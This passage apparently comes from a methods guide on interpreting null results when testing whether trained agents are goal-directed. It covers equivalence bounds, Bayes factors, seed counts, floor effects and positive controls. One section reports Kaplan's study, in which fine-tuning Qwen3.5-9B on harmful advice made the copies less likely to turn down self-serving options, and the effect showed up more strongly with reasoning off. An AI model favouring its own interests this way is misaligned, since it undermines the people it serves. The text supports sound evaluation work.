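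A researcher can estimate the number of runs needed in advance. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true drop is zero, Lakens's approximation gives:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × (SD / Δ)² = 8.57 × (0.17 / 0.16)² ≈ 10

About twelve runs is safer, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. If the true drop is 0.08, half the bound, the researcher needs about 30 runs for the same chance of success.

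A real drop can also be too small to matter. With 200 runs, a mean drop of 0.03 would differ significantly from zero but lie well inside the bound.

### Who may dispute the bound

The bound in this example is open to a strong objection. It is a fifth of the drop in accepted chests, but a goal-directed agent's key collecting may fall by less than its acceptance of chests. If most keys lie close to the agent's route, a goal-directed agent might collect only 0.20 fewer keys. An agent with a true drop of 0.15 would then be inside the bound despite showing three quarters of the goal-directed response.

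Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe a bound with a firmer basis. In their example, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and earlier work suggests that acidity could explain this if the muscle's pH changed by about 0.3. They suggest a bound of 0.1, so if the pH changes by less than that, acidity is not a sufficient explanation. The equivalent in the maze would be a fraction of the drop in key collecting that a goal-directed agent shows in the same mazes.

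A critic who thinks the agent is partly goal-directed may also want a narrower bound. If the bound is 0.08, the interval from 20 runs no longer fits inside it, and the researcher would need about 40 runs even if the true drop were zero. Lakens allows researchers without a better criterion to set the bound at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but they then can't claim that a smaller effect is meaningless to everyone. If researchers publish the interval, readers can apply their own bounds.

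### Weighing two hypotheses with a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

B = probability of the data if devaluation reduces key collecting / probability of the data if it has no effect

By convention, a B above 3 is substantial evidence for a drop, a B below 1/3 is substantial evidence for no drop, and anything in between is weak evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by B gives the odds after the test, as in the earlier calculation for habit.

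The researcher no longer needs a smallest effect of interest, but has to specify how large a drop the first hypothesis predicts. Dienes suggests taking a maximum from another condition. Here the maximum drop could be the 0.80 from the direct offers, with every drop from 0 to 0.80 treated as equally plausible. Another option is a half-normal distribution, in which small drops are more plausible than large ones. The table uses the same invented data, with the standard error multiplied by 1 + 20/(n − 1)², as Dienes recommends for small samples.

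| Drops predicted if devaluation has an effect | B, 20 runs | B, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally plausible from 0 to 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Half-normal, standard deviation 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Half-normal, standard deviation 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

In the first row, even 5 runs seem to give substantial evidence for no drop. The hypothesis in that row puts 80% of its probability on drops above 0.16, so a mean near zero counts heavily against it. The hypothesis in the second row also allows drops of up to about 0.80, but the result with 5 runs is inconclusive. Dienes advises running more subjects when equally reasonable versions of a hypothesis lead to different conclusions. With 20 runs, the data favour no drop over either version. The last row is for a theory that predicts only small drops, and even 20 runs can't exclude it.

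### Why an episode is not an observation

The researcher in the example has 1,000 pairs of episodes, 50 from each of 20 runs, but only 20 independent observations. Episodes from one run share the same trained agent, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating such episodes as independent, and recommends reducing each run to one number.

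The mistake can turn an inconclusive result into a convincing null. Suppose that true drops vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.16, and that the drop in a single maze varies around its run's true value with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard deviation of a run's average over m mazes is then:

√(0.16² + 0.40² / m)

With 50 mazes this is 0.17, as in the example, and with 5,000 it is still 0.16. A researcher with 5 runs who treats the 250 pairs of episodes as independent would calculate a 90% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08, which is well inside the bound, but the correct interval is −0.13 to 0.19.

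Whether to count episodes or trained agents depends on the claim. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one rat and a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies. Many episodes from one agent can show that this agent's behavior didn't change, but a claim about what the training method usually produces requires several training runs.

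Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these sources of variation separately in 60 runs of a task in which an agent has to find and pick up a ball. About ten seeds, each used for both kinds of agent, were enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred seeds, because 76% of its variation came from randomness in the evaluation episodes. For the same reason, recording the share of keys an agent collects is better than classifying the agent as still collecting or not.

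A few runs can also agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), the confidence interval on two of eight tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to be similar. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure, in which case the algorithm looks better and more consistent than it is.

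Rare runs matter for a null result too. If 19 agents show no drop and one shows a drop of 0.60, the mean is 0.03 and the interval fits inside the bound, even though one agent was clearly collecting keys for the chests. Patterson and colleagues recommend looking at the distribution of runs before choosing an interval. Their default is the bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable.

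Training enough language models to interpret a null result is expensive. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard formula for comparing two groups gives 16 seeds per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99 seeds per condition. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that 200 evaluation questions do not count as 200 training seeds, so adding questions is not a substitute for adding seeds.

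A researcher with only one trained model can still test it, but the unit of analysis is then an independently written scenario. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases of each question and counted them as one unit because their answers are correlated. For comparing several versions of a model on the same questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analysing all the versions together and correcting for the number of comparisons.

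### When the score has no room to move

More runs don't help if the score has little room to fall. If the control copies collect only 10% of the keys, even an agent that stopped collecting entirely would show a drop of only 0.10, which is inside the bound of 0.16. This floor effect could produce a precise but misleading finding of equivalence. Kimi K2.5's rare use of one coding method, described earlier, posed the same problem.

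A ceiling effect occurs when the agent collects every key whatever the chests are worth, perhaps because the keys lie directly in its path or because it has nothing else to do. Devaluing the chests may have greatly weakened the agent's tendency to seek keys without changing the count. The runs will also be very similar, which narrows the interval and makes the null result look stronger.

The experimenter can avoid both problems by adding an exit with a small reward and placing keys at different distances from the route to it. In a pilot, the control copies should collect perhaps half to three quarters of the keys, so that a large drop is possible and the agent has to give something up to collect each key.

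### An agent that should change

A positive control tests whether the procedure can detect goal-directed action. The experimenter puts an agent known to be goal-directed through the same devaluation and mazes, and checks that it collects fewer keys. Without this check, a null result might come from mazes that give no agent a reason to change its behaviour. Lakens points out that a badly run experiment can also produce equivalence, and that sceptics can only resolve this doubt by repeating the experiment.

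One candidate for the positive control is a planner whose code guarantees that it uses the current value of chests. But a planner that calculates every route perfectly may respond to a devaluation that is too weak or too brief to affect a neural network. A copy of the tested agent from early in training is a closer match, if other evidence shows that it is goal-directed. The positive control's drop should be well above the bound. It also gives a standard for judging the size of the tested agent's drop, which the direct offers could not.

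Kaplan used positive controls of several strengths. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on medical advice, with the share of harmful examples ranging from none to all. He then measured how often each copy turned down options that served its own interests. The copy trained only on harmful advice turned down such options 12 percentage points less often than the copy trained only on good advice, so the test could detect a change. He also questioned each copy twice to confirm that the test found no difference where none existed.

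The copy trained on 75% harmful advice differed from the good-advice copy by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. This null result was precise and the positive control succeeded, but the model had been reasoning before it answered. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same copy differed by 30 points. Researchers should therefore run devaluation tests on language models with reasoning both on and off, and should not extend a null result in one setting to the other.

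### What to fix before the test

A researcher who sees the interval first can always find a bound that contains it. Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix his reference bound of 5 points before taking the measurements. The researcher should write down the following before the main test:

- **The measure.** This includes the one number that will summarise each run and the mazes that will produce it. Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 new maps sealed until the analysis was fixed, then used them once.
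- **The bound and the reason for it.** For a Bayes factor, this means the range of drops that the alternative predicts.
- **The conditions for interpreting a null result.** These are how far acceptance of chests has to fall, how many keys the control copies have to collect, and how large a drop the positive control has to show.
- **The number of runs.** Published effects are a risky guide, because small studies tend to exaggerate them. Going by the effect that Tricomi and colleagues found, de Wit and colleagues needed only 16 people in total, but they recruited at least 24 per group to be able to detect an effect about half as large.
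- **What to do if the result is inconclusive.** Adding runs until an equivalence test succeeds raises the risk of a false null, so any extension needs a rule set in advance. Dienes argues that a Bayes factor keeps its meaning whenever the researcher stops, which makes it the better choice if the number of runs can't be settled beforehand.
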